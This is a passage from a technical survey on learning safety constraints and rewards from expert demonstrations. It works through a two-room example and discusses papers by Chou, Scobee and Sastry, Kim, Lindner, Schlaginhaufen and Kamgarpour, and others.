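The reward cap explains almost any expert's behaviour, but only if the threshold is positive or some costs are negative. If the threshold is 0 and no cost is negative, the cap no longer works, and the search for a cost function becomes a search for a hard constraint, which is a set of forbidden state-action pairs. The expert's total cost must then be 0, so every pair in the demonstrations must have zero cost. Any pair with a positive cost is forbidden, whether that cost is 0.1 or 1,000. If some costs were negative, an agent could use a pair with a positive cost and offset it with negative costs elsewhere.

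The two rooms have four state-action pairs and so 16 possible forbidden sets. An expert who always switches shows that switching is safe in both rooms. That leaves four sets, since staying in A and staying in B may each be forbidden or not.

### Rewards the expert passed up

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, also use the trajectories the expert did not take. They assume that the observer knows the reward, the transitions and each task's start and goal. If a trajectory satisfies the known constraints and earns more reward than the expert's, some part of it must break an unknown constraint, because otherwise an optimal expert would have taken it.

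In the two rooms, moving to B and staying there earns 1, while the expert earns only 2/3. That policy uses two pairs, switching in A and staying in B. The expert switches in A, so that pair is safe and staying in B must be forbidden. Staying in A may or may not be forbidden, because once staying in B is forbidden, no policy that ever stays in A earns more than 2/3. The forbidden set therefore contains either staying in B alone or staying in both rooms, and no amount of this expert's behaviour can show which.

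A declined trajectory usually reveals less than this, because it shows only that at least one of its steps is forbidden. Chou and colleagues therefore look for better trajectories that differ from the demonstration in as few places as possible. If only one state differs, that state must be unsafe. To find every state that must be unsafe, they divide the space into cells, assume one cell is safe and use a solver to check whether any unsafe set still fits all the trajectories. If none does, the cell must be unsafe.

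They tested the inference in a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped obstacle, where an expert took the shortest safe paths. Before any demonstrations there were 2²⁵ possible obstacles, about 34 million. The table shows how many were left:

| Evidence | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells the expert used | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| The same, plus shorter paths the expert declined | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

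The count never reaches one because two cells remain uncertain. Every shorter path through one also passes through the other, so either or both could be unsafe.

Chou and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent can move at most a distance d in one step, an observer can prove states unsafe only within d of the obstacle's edge. A path that goes deeper must first land in this outer layer, which is enough to explain why the expert avoided the path. Demonstrations therefore cannot distinguish a solid obstacle from a hollow one with a thick enough shell.

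The inference also depends on how good the observer assumes the expert is. Suppose the observer allows for an expert who earns only two-thirds of the best permitted return. Always switching can then be explained without a constraint, because it earns 2/3 and the best unconstrained return is 1. Chou and colleagues handle imperfect experts by counting a trajectory as unsafe only if it beats the demonstration by more than the expert's largest possible shortfall, which can leave few unsafe trajectories to learn from.

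### The smallest set or the largest

An observer who has to act must choose one of the remaining sets. The smallest forbids only what is needed to explain the expert's behaviour, and the largest forbids everything the expert never did. In the two-room example, they differ only in whether staying in A is forbidden. Suppose the agent's next task gives a reward of 1 for each step in A. Under the smallest set, the agent stays in A and gets a return of 2, but it breaks the constraint at every step if staying was forbidden. Under the largest set, the agent keeps switching rooms and gets a return of 4/3. This is safe but loses a third of the possible return if staying was allowed.

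Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Chou and colleagues offer no principled way to rank the remaining sets, and propose ranking them by how probable each makes the demonstrations. In their model, for deterministic transitions, a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(βR), where R is its return and β is large for an expert who rarely makes mistakes. Forbidding a pair removes some trajectories and makes the remaining ones more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes their search as greedy. The search starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the pair that most raises the likelihood of the demonstrations.

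For episodes of three steps in the two rooms, the probability of switching three times is:

| Forbidden | Careful expert (factor 10) | Noisy expert (factor 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 14% |
| Staying in A | 4% | 28% |
| Staying in B | 48% | 25% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

The search correctly forbids staying in B first when the expert is careful, but with a noisy expert it first forbids staying in A, which does not explain why the expert keeps leaving the room with the reward. In both cases the likelihood is highest when everything unseen is forbidden, so the set of constraints stays small only if the search stops early. This may be why later papers describe the method in opposite ways. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) cites it for the aim of finding the minimal set, while Kim and colleagues cite it as an example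 of work that often forbids all behaviour the expert did not show.

Which error is more likely depends on the kind of expert. An entropy-regularised expert takes every permitted action some of the time, so an action that never appears in a long record is probably forbidden. For the careful expert in the table, ten identical demonstrations make "staying in A and staying in B are both forbidden" about 1,600 times as likely as "only staying in B is forbidden". A strictly optimal expert never stays in A under either set, so a longer record doesn't help tell the two sets apart.

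Even unlimited data from an entropy-regularised expert may not reveal the rule the expert has in mind. Suppose a third room has only one exit, which leads into a pit, and the only rule is not to fall into the pit. A careful expert avoids the room as well as the pit. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that the optimal policies are the same whether the constraint forbids only failure or every state from which failure is inevitable. They also prove that, with an entropy-regularised expert and exact optimisation, constraint learning recovers the larger set of forbidden states, which control engineers call a backward reachable tube.

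That set depends on what the agent can do. If someone adds a safe exit to the third room, entering the room becomes harmless, but the learned constraint still forbids it. Qadri and colleagues learned constraints from demonstrations by two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle. The car with weaker steering and speed control had a larger region from which a crash was unavoidable, and so a larger learned constraint. That constraint is too restrictive for the more agile car. The researchers suggest learning a constraint for each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. The result would still include any state from which none of the vehicles could escape.

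### Several tasks under one constraint

More demonstrations of the same task may not show whether staying in A is forbidden, but one demonstration of another task can. If an expert who earns 1 for each step in A stays there, staying is allowed. If the expert switches and accepts a return of 4/3 instead of 2, staying must be forbidden.

Kim and colleagues build this idea into the alternating method described earlier. Each task has its own known reward, and all tasks share the same transitions and the same unknown constraint. Each round now produces one policy per task, then a single cost function that maximises the cost of these policies relative to the experts', summed over all tasks. Assigning a cost to anything an expert does works against this objective, so demonstrations from one task can show that behaviour which seemed forbidden in another is allowed.

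They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as 1 towards the constraint. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal on the right-hand side and two possible starting points on the left. The program was given demonstrations of all ten tasks but never interacted with the true maze. After one round its policies matched the experts' reward and safety, and after more rounds the learned constraint approximately reproduced the walls.

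With demonstrations of only one task, the same method learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate constraints and then taking their average or maximum also failed. The maximum keeps every false wall from all ten constraints. Training on all the tasks together prevents this, because a false wall across one expert's route is penalised even if it would help to explain another's. Kim and colleagues tested the policies on the ten training tasks, so the results are weaker evidence about new tasks.

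They also compared their single-task method with Chou and colleagues' on a rule about the robot's position. Sampling whole trajectories of more than 1,000 steps was infeasible, so they replaced the sampling in Chou and colleagues' method with a search over policies, and its exact solver with a regression. The error in the learned constraint was 0.000 for their own method and 0.311 for this modified version. The comparison shows that the original method is hard to scale up, but it doesn't show that its inference is unsound.

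### How many experts determine a cost function?

For constraints on expected cost, Kim and colleagues also give a condition under which varied experts determine the cost function itself. Their Lemma 3.2 assumes a threshold of 0 and |S||A| optimal experts with different policies. Every expert's occupancy measure must lie in the relative interior of the polytope, away from its edges, and none may be a mixture of the others. Under these conditions, only the true cost function and its multiples give a cost of 0 to every difference between two experts' occupancy measures.

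The conclusion is false as stated. The idea behind it is that experts who use up their whole allowance all have the same expected cost, so they lie on the straight cut that the constraint makes across the polytope, and enough points determine the cut. But other cost functions also give a cost of 0 to the difference between any two of these experts' occupancy measures. A cost function that is 1 everywhere does this, because the entries of every occupancy measure have the same total, so the entries of any difference sum to 0. With discounting and a shared starting state, so does every cost function made only of potential shaping, because shaping changes all policies' costs equally.

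Two experts in the two rooms show this. As in the first section, staying in B costs 1 and the threshold is 0.5. One expert earns 1 for every step in B. The other earns 1 for staying in B and loses 1 for leaving it, and its best allowed policy is to stay in A two-thirds of the time and never leave B.

| Occupancy measure | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for every step in B | 0 | 7/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
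| Paid for staying in B, fined for leaving | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Difference | −1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The true cost function gives the difference a cost of 0 because both experts stay in B equally often. The constant cost function does too, since −1 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 0, and so do the shaping lists for A and B from the earlier rank test. The null space has three dimensions instead of one. In general, for a discounted task and a constraint that separates some policies from others, the null space has at least |S| + 1 dimensions.

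The lemma's conditions are also wrong for its purpose. Points on a circle are never mixtures of one another, but any number of them span only a plane. In the two rooms, by contrast, the four experts that the lemma requires cannot exist, because the cut is a line segment and, among any three points on a line, one is a mixture of the other two.

The interior condition is even stranger. A strictly optimal expert at an interior point of the polytope could move in any direction, and only the constraint stops it from earning more reward. This is possible only if its reward rises in exactly the same direction as the cost. Every expert's reward would then rank policies just as the cost function does, so the tasks would not be varied.

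A weaker result holds if the constraint instead cuts through the inside of the polytope and every expert's expected cost is exactly at the threshold. Then |S|(|A| − 1) experts are enough if they are affinely independent, meaning that no expert's occupancy measure lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others'. Their occupancy measures determine where the constraint cuts the polytope, and any better policy that an expert declined shows which side is forbidden. The observer then knows exactly which policies are allowed, and this determines the cost function up to scaling and shaping, as shown earlier. In the two rooms, the two experts in the table are enough.

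If the threshold is known to be 0, the observer can require each expert's total cost to be 0, instead of only requiring the experts' totals to be equal. This rules out adding a constant to the costs. In the two-room example, assigning a cost of 3/4 to staying in B and −1/4 to everything else meets the requirement. Adding k to each of these costs would raise both experts' totals by 2k, so k must be 0. If the known threshold is 0.5 instead, rescaling the costs can still offset an added constant. For example, assigning a cost of 7/4 to staying in B and −1/4 to everything else allows the same policies as the original cost function.

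Shaping is still possible if the potential is 0 in the starting state. It doesn't affect which policies are allowed in this environment, but it can matter when the transitions change, as it does for rewards.

None of this applies to hard constraints with non-negative costs. An expert in the interior of the polytope uses every state-action pair, so a total cost of 0 would mean that nothing is forbidden. Varied tasks still help, but by showing that particular pairs are safe or forbidden.

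### Is exact recovery worth the effort?

Kim and colleagues call identifiability "too strong a goal" because it means estimating the cost everywhere, including in states that no future task will give an agent a reason to visit. Instead of relying on their lemma, they assume that tasks come at random from a fixed distribution. With enough training tasks, one of the learned constraints leads to policies that, on average over new tasks, are nearly as safe as the experts' and earn nearly as much reward.

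One of their experiments supports this view. When they added random noise to the experts' actions, their method no longer recovered the true constraint exactly, but the policy it learned was still as safe as the noisy experts and earned more reward. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) goes further and trains a policy without trying to recover the constraint. It trains the policy on its own estimates of how safe individual states are, including states outside the demonstrations.

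The guarantee for new tasks can require many tasks, however. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate constraints and we want to know each one's average excess cost per step to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. The standard bound that Kim and colleagues use then requires about 2,100 tasks, compared with ten in the maze, though such bounds are usually pessimistic. The guarantee also covers only an average, so a household robot could satisfy it while breaking plates in one rare kind of job. The guarantee no longer applies if the mix of tasks or the transitions change.

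In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a case for recovering an explicit constraint rather than learning a correction to the known reward that makes the expert's policy optimal without any constraint. In the two rooms, a penalty of 0.5 for staying in B is enough to make always switching the best policy. But if a new task gives a reward of 10 for each step in B, an agent with that penalty earns 9.5 by moving to B and staying there, and only 6.67 by always switching. The agent therefore stays in B, which a hard constraint against staying there would still prevent.

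Yue, Wang and colleagues prove that learned costs preserve safety wherever the critical regions of the old and new environments overlap, but that differences in rewards or transitions can cancel out a reward correction. Their upper bound on the number of samples is larger for constraints than for reward corrections by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 4 when γ is 0.5 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. Because these are only upper bounds, they do not prove that constraints need that many more samples.

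This argument supports recovering which actions are forbidden, which does not require the exact cost function. In the example, any positive cost for staying in B would be enough. The observer needs to know whether each pair that a new task makes attractive is forbidden, and the maze shows how badly a constraint can fail when that is unknown. The statistical guarantee is enough for an agent that will face many ordinary tasks of a familiar kind. For rare tasks with serious consequences, the observer needs to know which parts of the constraint the demonstrations do not determine.

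### Keeping every constraint that fits

One way to keep track of what remains undetermined is to estimate a whole set of constraints. Yue, Li and Liu do this for cost functions, using the reward advantage of an action. This is the return from taking the action once and then following the expert, minus the expert's return from the same state. If an action that the expert never takes has a positive advantage, it must be forbidden. Chou and colleagues reason the same way about trajectories that differ from the demonstration in one place.

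In the two rooms, always switching has a value of 2/3 from A and 4/3 from B. Staying once in B has a value of 1 + 0.5 × 4/3 = 5/3, so its advantage is 1/3 and it must be forbidden. Staying once in A has a value of 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3, so its advantage is −1/3. For hard constraints, the method's set of feasible costs then contains every function that assigns a positive cost to staying in B and zero to everything else.

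Yue, Li and Liu deliberately include only minimal constraints in this set, so it leaves out others that also fit. If staying in A is also forbidden, for example, the true constraint is missing. In two of the four gridworlds in their experiments, some forbidden cells had no effect on the expert's best route, so the learned constraint never fully matched the true one. For soft constraints, the theory also assumes a deterministic expert, which excludes experts who randomise to bring their expected cost to exactly the threshold.

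Within those limits, they prove how many samples an agent needs to estimate the set when it must explore to learn the transitions. The sample count grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. With that many samples, every cost function in the true set has a close counterpart in the estimated set, and vice versa. One of their two exploration strategies, which considers only policies that could still be optimal, needed the fewest samples of the six they compared.

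*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) represents the remaining possibilities as a probability distribution over constraint functions. Where a demonstrated path touches an obstacle, the observer can infer a point on the obstacle's boundary and the direction the boundary faces there, because the path would have been shorter without the obstacle. The method fits a Gaussian process, a distribution over smooth functions, to these points and draws several plausible constraints from it. The expert then demonstrates a path between a start and goal chosen so that the shortest safe route should touch the most uncertain part of the boundary. In simulations of a wheeled vehicle and a quadcopter, and in tests with a real robot arm, this gave more accurate constraints than choosing the start and goal at random.

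The Gaussian process assumes a certain kind of smoothness, so its distribution is narrower than the set of constraints that fit the data. A small obstacle far from every demonstrated path could fit all the data and still be very improbable under the model. Asking for informative paths reduces the risk of missing such an obstacle but does not remove it, because the method chooses those paths using the same distribution.

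Recent work also tries to infer constraints without examples of unsafe behaviour. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, first learn a model of the transitions from safe demonstrations. They then use the model to generate nearby trajectories that would earn more reward, without needing a robot to carry them out, and treat these as evidence of what the expert was not allowed to do. In simulated control tasks, the method recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that learn from a fixed dataset, and it produced safer policies.

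This is the same inference as Chou and colleagues', except that the observer learns the transitions instead of knowing them in advance, so the learned model has to be right. If the model wrongly predicts that a car can take a bend at high speed, the faster trajectory looks like one the expert chose not to take, and the method may learn a speed limit when the only real limit is the tyres' grip. The error is harmless for that car, which couldn't have taken the bend faster anyway, but applying the same limit to a car with better tyres would slow it down unnecessarily.

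## Telling a reward from a constraint

An expert who keeps switching rooms, although it could collect more by staying in B, may be obeying a rule against staying there or may dislike staying. In the last two sections, we ruled out dislike by assuming that the observer knew the reward. An observer who is unsure of the reward has to consider both explanations. They lead to different predictions, because a large enough gain outweighs a dislike but not a rule. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a self-driving car that must not hit pedestrians, and find it more natural to express this requirement as a hard constraint than as a penalty in the reward.

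### A constraint acts like a price

With a reward of 1 for each step in B, always switching is the best policy if a rule forbids staying there. It is also the best policy if the penalty for staying is at least 1/3, which is how much more an agent would earn without the penalty by moving to B and staying there than by always switching (at exactly 1/3 the two policies tie). A strictly optimal expert's behaviour in this one task therefore cannot show whether the expert is following a rule or avoiding a penalty.

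The same holds for limits on expected cost. Suppose an entropy-regularised expert must keep J(π, c) at or below β. Replace the limit with a price ξ for each unit of cost, and refund the price of the allowance β. The expert then maximises

J(π, r) + λ × (entropy of its choices) − ξ [J(π, c) − β].

The refund ξβ is the same for every policy, so this is an unconstrained problem with reward r − ξc. If the limit matters, the expert exceeds it when the price is 0. As the price rises, the expert incurs less cost, until at some price it incurs exactly β. At that price, the expert's score equals its original reward. Any other allowed policy incurs a cost of at most β, so its score is at least its original reward but no higher than the expert's score. The best policy at this price is therefore the best allowed policy.

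Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use Lagrangian duality to prove that, with any strictly convex regulariser, a constrained expert behaves exactly like an unconstrained one with the reward r − ξc.

Without a regulariser, the equivalence holds in only one direction. For example, a strictly optimal expert who may stay in B for at most half a discounted step stays with probability 3/5. The matching multiplier is ξ = 1/3, which makes staying and switching in B equally good. The expert's policy is therefore optimal for r − ξc, but so is staying in B forever, which exceeds the limit.

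A hard constraint on an entropy-regularised expert is another exception, because no finite penalty reduces an action's probability to 0. With λ = 1, an expert who faces a penalty of 10 for staying in B still stays there about once in every 20,000 visits. A long enough record can therefore distinguish a prohibition from any particular penalty, though it cannot rule out a still larger one.

### Changing the stakes

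A given penalty is fixed, but the penalty needed to match a constraint rises with what the expert could gain by breaking the constraint. If each step in B earns R, staying there earns R and always switching earns 2R/3, so a rule against staying has the same effect as a penalty of R/3. An expert with a fixed penalty of 1 stops switching once R exceeds 3, but one who obeys the rule never stops.

An observer can therefore test the two explanations by varying R, but a prohibition is easier to refute than to confirm. If the expert switches at R = 2 and stays at R = 4, no rule forbids staying, and the penalty lies between 2/3 and 4/3. If the expert still switches at R = 10, either a rule forbids staying or the penalty is at least 10/3. Testing higher stakes can raise this lower bound but can never rule out a penalty. Both explanations give the same forecasts at stakes no higher than those already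 tested, provided that the expert's dislike of staying does not grow with the reward.

### When the observer knows the constraint but not the reward

Suppose the observer has the written rules and wants to know what the expert values. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Theorem 4.5 describes every reward that fits. For an entropy-regularised expert, they are the rewards of the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(next state)] + Σ ξᵢ cᵢ(s, a),

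where v is any function of the state and each ξᵢ is any number that is at least 0. The sum includes only active constraints, meaning those whose limit the expert exactly reaches. Without this sum, the formula is the earlier one for an expert without constraints. Each active constraint adds a direction in which the reward can grow without any change in behaviour.

Adding ξc to the reward raises an allowed policy's return by ξJ(π, c), which is at most ξβ. The expert is exactly at its limit, so its return rises by the full ξβ and no allowed policy can overtake it. The theorem also shows that there are no further directions.

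Its general form covers any convex regulariser f. An occupancy measure μ is optimal for r if and only if

r ∈ ∂f(μ) + 𝒰 + 𝒞(μ) + ℰ(μ).

Here ∂f(μ) is the set of slopes of the regulariser at μ, 𝒰 contains all potential-shaping terms, and 𝒞(μ) contains the non-negative combinations of active cost functions. ℰ(μ) allows lower rewards for state-action pairs the expert never uses. With no regulariser and no constraints, this reduces to the rewards listed earlier for a strictly optimal expert.

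Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Example 4.4 adds a cap of 3/4 on the better action's probability to the earlier one-state example, in which two actions earn 0 and 2 and λ is 1. The cap lowers that probability from 88% to 75%. The log odds are then ln 3, or about 1.10, and the cap's Lagrange multiplier is the remaining 0.90 of the reward gap. An observer who doesn't know about the cap wrongly concludes that the rewards differ by 1.10, while one who knows about it correctly concludes only that they differ by at least 1.10.

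Changing the stakes can recover the missing number, even though the observer doesn't know the original reward. It is enough to know by how much the reward for the better action has changed:

| Change in the better action's reward | Choices of an expert with the cap | Choices of an expert with no cap and a gap of 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 52% |
| None | 75% | 75% |
| +3 | 75% | 98% |

Raising the reward reveals the cap, because the capped expert does not respond. Lowering the reward changes the capped expert's choices only once the reduction exceeds 0.90, so the true gap before the reduction must have been 1.10 + 0.90 = 2.

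In the two rooms, ignoring a constraint can produce a unique answer that is wrong. The strictly optimal expert described earlier stays in B with probability 3/5. An observer who doesn't know about the limit infers from this randomness that staying and switching in B are equally good. Apart from rewards that make all policies tie, this leaves a single policy ordering, at 45°. An observer who knows the limit is left with every direction from 0° to 45°, including the true reward at about 34°.

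### Lifting the constraints in a gridworld

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested how much this matters in a grid of 36 cells. The agent moved as intended 90% of the time and otherwise landed in a random neighbouring cell. It earned 0.5 in two of the cells and nothing in the rest. The expert could spend no more than 2% of its discounted time in each of two rectangular areas.

The learning program received the expert's exact occupancy measure, so sampling error played no part. One version could assign rewards only to the 20 cells on the edge of the grid, which passes the feature-rank test described earlier with the cost functions included. Another could assign a reward to every cell, which fails the test. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran each version with and without the limits in its model, then computed the best policies for the learned rewards, first with the limits in force and then with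 the limits lifted:

| Cells that can have a reward | Limits in the model? | Error in visits, limits in force | Error in visits, limits lifted | Loss, limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge only | Yes | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| All | Yes | below 0.00001 | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| Edge only | No | 0.095 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| All | No | 0.0093 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

(The error in visits is the sum of absolute differences between the learned and expert occupancy measures, scaled so that each adds up to 1. The loss is per step and includes the entropy term.)

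Among the programs that ignored the limits, the one with a reward for every cell imitated the expert ten times as closely while the limits applied, but lost twice as much once they were removed. Such a program can imitate a limit by penalising the restricted cells, and the penalties remain after the limit is gone.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a loss as small as the one in the second row. The program could have raised the reward in the restricted areas by any amount and still fitted the expert perfectly. The size of the loss depends on which of the fitting rewards the search happened to find.

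### When the observer knows neither

If the rewards are completely unknown, demonstrations can prove that some behaviour is allowed but not that any is forbidden. Every policy is optimal under some reward, so an observer can explain each expert's behaviour with a separate reward and no constraint. The same demonstrations are also consistent with a constraint that forbids everything the experts did not do.

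Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) take a cautious position between these extremes in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Their main example is traffic, where drivers have different destinations and habits but obey the same rules. The observer knows that every demonstration is safe, but doesn't know the rules or what each driver wants.

CoCoRL describes each policy by its expected discounted totals of certain features, such as speed or distance to other cars. It then allows every policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrations' totals, and so lie in their convex hull. If the costs are linear in the features and the demonstrations are safe, each of these policies is also safe, because its cost is the same weighted average of the demonstrations' costs. This argument doesn't require the experts to be optimal.

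The hull is also the largest set the observer can guarantee to be safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside it, Lindner and colleagues construct a constraint that forbids that policy and is consistent with all the demonstrations. The construction is easy because the unknown rewards might be constant, and then every allowed policy is optimal.

Suppose one expert never leaves A and another always switches. If state-action pairs are the features, no policy in the hull stays in B. An agent whose new task gives a reward of 1 for staying in B therefore gets nothing, although it could get 1 if staying is allowed. Kim and colleagues criticise the method for this, arguing that an agent that can only replay what experts have done cannot generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task.

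Their criticism is right when the features describe behaviour completely, but it goes too far when the features are coarser. Suppose the only feature is being in B, which happens 0 times for one expert and 2/3 times for the other. The hull now allows a policy that, with probability 2/3, moves to B and stays there, and otherwise never leaves A. No expert did this, and it earns 2/3 on the new task. But if the real rule forbids staying in B, the policy breaks it. With coarse features, the agent can do new things only by assuming that the features include everything the rules depend on. Kim and colleagues' own method generalises by assuming instead that the observer knows each task's reward and a class of reasonable constraints.

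With enough variety in the demonstrations, the hull grows until the agent loses nothing. Lindner and colleagues prove this for optimal experts whose rewards come from the same distribution as the agent's future tasks. With ten corners in the true safe set, their bound requires about 1,060 demonstrations for a 95% chance of no loss on a new task. They extend the result to noisy experts, but that proof treats a probability density as a probability. A noisy expert choosing from a continuous range of policies almost never lands exactly on a corner, so the loss should shrink towards 0 without reaching it.

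In experiments, CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe. One set used grids of 100 cells with limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells. With more demonstrations, CoCoRL approached the best safe return, even when the agent faced new goals or stopped making random moves. An idealised imitator, which reused whichever demonstrated policy had the highest return, did as well as CoCoRL in the original grid but became unsafe when the transitions changed. This is because the imitator copies actions, which can produce different feature totals in a new environment, while the hull limits the totals themselves.

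The other set used a simulated road junction. After about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL produced safe policies with high returns, and it could drive straight on after learning only from demonstrations of left and right turns. Sometimes its search found no policy inside the hull, and the car then stopped before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward.

### Why a shared penalty fails

Lindner and colleagues also tried inverse reinforcement learning, which puts the rules into the learned reward. The resulting drivers usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the task. They broke more rules when a learned penalty was added to a new reward. Lindner and colleagues think this was probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. In the grids, even a version that was given every expert's reward and had to learn only a shared penalty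 was unsafe.

This failure has a theoretical basis. In the two rooms, an expert who may stay in B for at most half a discounted step behaves the same way whether each step in B earns 1 or 10. To explain that behaviour, the penalty must be exactly 1/3 in the first task and exactly 10/3 in the second. Lindner and colleagues prove the general point with one state and two actions, neither of which the agent may choose more than half the time, so it must choose each exactly half the time. If both actions earn 1, any penalties must be equal, but if they earn 0 and 1, the penalty for the second action must be larger by 1, so no single set of penalties can explain the behaviour in both tasks.

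They use the same environment to show that inverse reinforcement learning can be unsafe even for a single task. Without a regulariser, a randomised policy is never the only optimal one, so any reward that makes the equal mixture optimal also makes it optimal to choose the same action every time, which breaks the rule. This doesn't contradict Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's equivalence, which requires a strictly convex regulariser.

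Kim and colleagues reply that the result about shared penalties doesn't apply to their method, which scales the learned cost separately for each task. In the example, a cost of 1 for the second action works if the scale is 0 in the first task and 1 in the second. But if a third task gives a reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, no non-negative multiple of the same cost can make the actions equally good. The environment has two constraints, and each needs its own cost function and scale. Their reply is sound for a single shared constraint, but one cost function may not be enough when there are several.

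### Learning a constraint as a correction to the reward

If a constraint acts like a weighted penalty, an observer who knows the reward can learn the weight and the cost function together, as Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) prove in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Kim and colleagues' method has three nested searches, for a cost function c, a weight ξ and a policy, but c and ξ matter only through their product ξc. If every positive multiple of a candidate cost function is also a candidate, the program can search for ξc directly, which is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with the known reward held fixed.

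Hugessen and colleagues compared this approach with an established constraint-learning method on five simulated control tasks. Their full version earned significantly more reward before the first violation on all four summary statistics, and broke the constraint significantly less often on three of the four. They caution that the methods also used different algorithms to train the policy, so the comparison doesn't show that the simpler approach is always better. They also didn't test the learned correction with a new reward, a setting in which Yue, Wang and colleagues showed that reward corrections can become unsafe.

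Hugessen and colleagues argue that the learned correction loses nothing in transfer, because an observer can treat it as a constraint again and find a new scale for it in each task. The earlier penalty of 0.5 for staying in B was too small once each step there earned 10, but it would still forbid staying if the observer used it as a cost with a threshold of 0.

This works only if the correction is a cost. With a bonus of 0.6 for leaving B, always switching is also the best policy in the original task. But if the observer turns this bonus into a constraint by requiring an agent to collect as much of it as the expert does, the agent can't remain in A, which may be safe. Hugessen and colleagues recommend restricting the learned costs to positive values, so that they can only discourage behaviour.

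Separating a constraint from its multiplier (the rate at which relaxing the constraint would improve the objective) requires evidence about where the constraint lies. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) studies linear systems with a known objective and unknown linear constraints on the state. The optimality condition that relates the objective to the constraints contains only the product of each constraint's coefficients and its multiplier. But if the observer knows how many constraints there are and when the trajectory touches each one, enough independent points of contact determine the constraints up to scale. Without that knowledge, the method alternates between estimating the constraints and the multipliers, and Papadimitriou and Li prove only that it reaches a stationary point, which may not be the true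 answer.

Even an exact correction doesn't show whether the expert was obeying a rule. Suppose the expert in the two rooms had a penalty of 1 for staying in B, but the observer treats it as a prohibition. When each step in B earns 10, the agent keeps switching and earns 6.67, although the expert would have stayed in B and netted 9. If staying in B was instead prohibited and the observer treats the prohibition as a penalty of 1, the agent breaks the rule at every step after it reaches B. Neither mistake has any effect in the original task, where each step in B earns 1 and both agents always switch.

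## Working with few demonstrations and several remaining rewards

An observer may fail to identify an expert's reward because there are too few demonstrations, or because several rewards would fit even unlimited demonstrations. More demonstrations can solve only the first problem.

Take the entropy-regularised expert in the two rooms, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and assume that its reward depends only on the room. If it chooses B with probability p, the reward gap r(B) − r(A) is λ/γ times the log-odds of p. An observer who has seen n choices can only estimate p, and the standard error of the estimated gap is approximately

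λ / (γ √(n p(1 − p))).

| Probability of choosing B | Reward gap | Standard error after 100 choices | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.40 | 75 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 0.46 | 100 |
| 90% | 4.39 | 0.67 | 208 |
| 99% | 9.19 | 2.01 | 1,894 |

The gap is hardest to estimate for the nearly deterministic expert, because the estimate depends on how often the expert chooses the worse room, A, and this expert does so only about once in 100 choices. There is a 37% chance that the record contains no such choice, which would make the estimated gap infinite. One such choice gives an estimate of 9.19 and two give 7.78, so even the standard error is only a rough guide.

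The error hardly matters for imitation, but it matters much more for predicting how the expert will respond to a new charge. If the estimated gap is one standard error too small or too large, the predicted probability of choosing B is 97.3% or 99.6% instead of 99%. If someone charges the expert 9 for each step in B, the expert will choose B 52% of the time, but the predictions from the same two estimates are 29% and 75%.

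With a million choices, the standard error for the 75% expert falls to 0.005. The observer then knows that the gap is very close to 2.20 if the reward depends only on the room, but a reward of 1.10 for each choice of B still fits the choices equally well.

### Guarantees for the return, the policy and the reward

In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour improved on a guarantee of their own from 2023. The earlier theorem bounds the return. It assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, that no feature exceeds R in size, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The learned policy then comes within ε of the expert's regularised return per step, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations is at least

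(32R²/ε²) log(2d/δ).

Each demonstration must also be long enough that discounting makes whatever would follow it negligible. With one feature per state-action pair in the two rooms, R = 5 is large enough to cover our expert's reward of 2.20 for each step in B. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 406,000 demonstrations.

A second part of the theorem turns this into a bound on the policy. With the same 406,000 demonstrations, the learned action probabilities are within about 22 percentage points of the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Estimating an action's probability by counting 100 choices gives a standard error of about 4 points. The theorem's bound is much looser because it must hold for every environment and expert that meet its assumptions.

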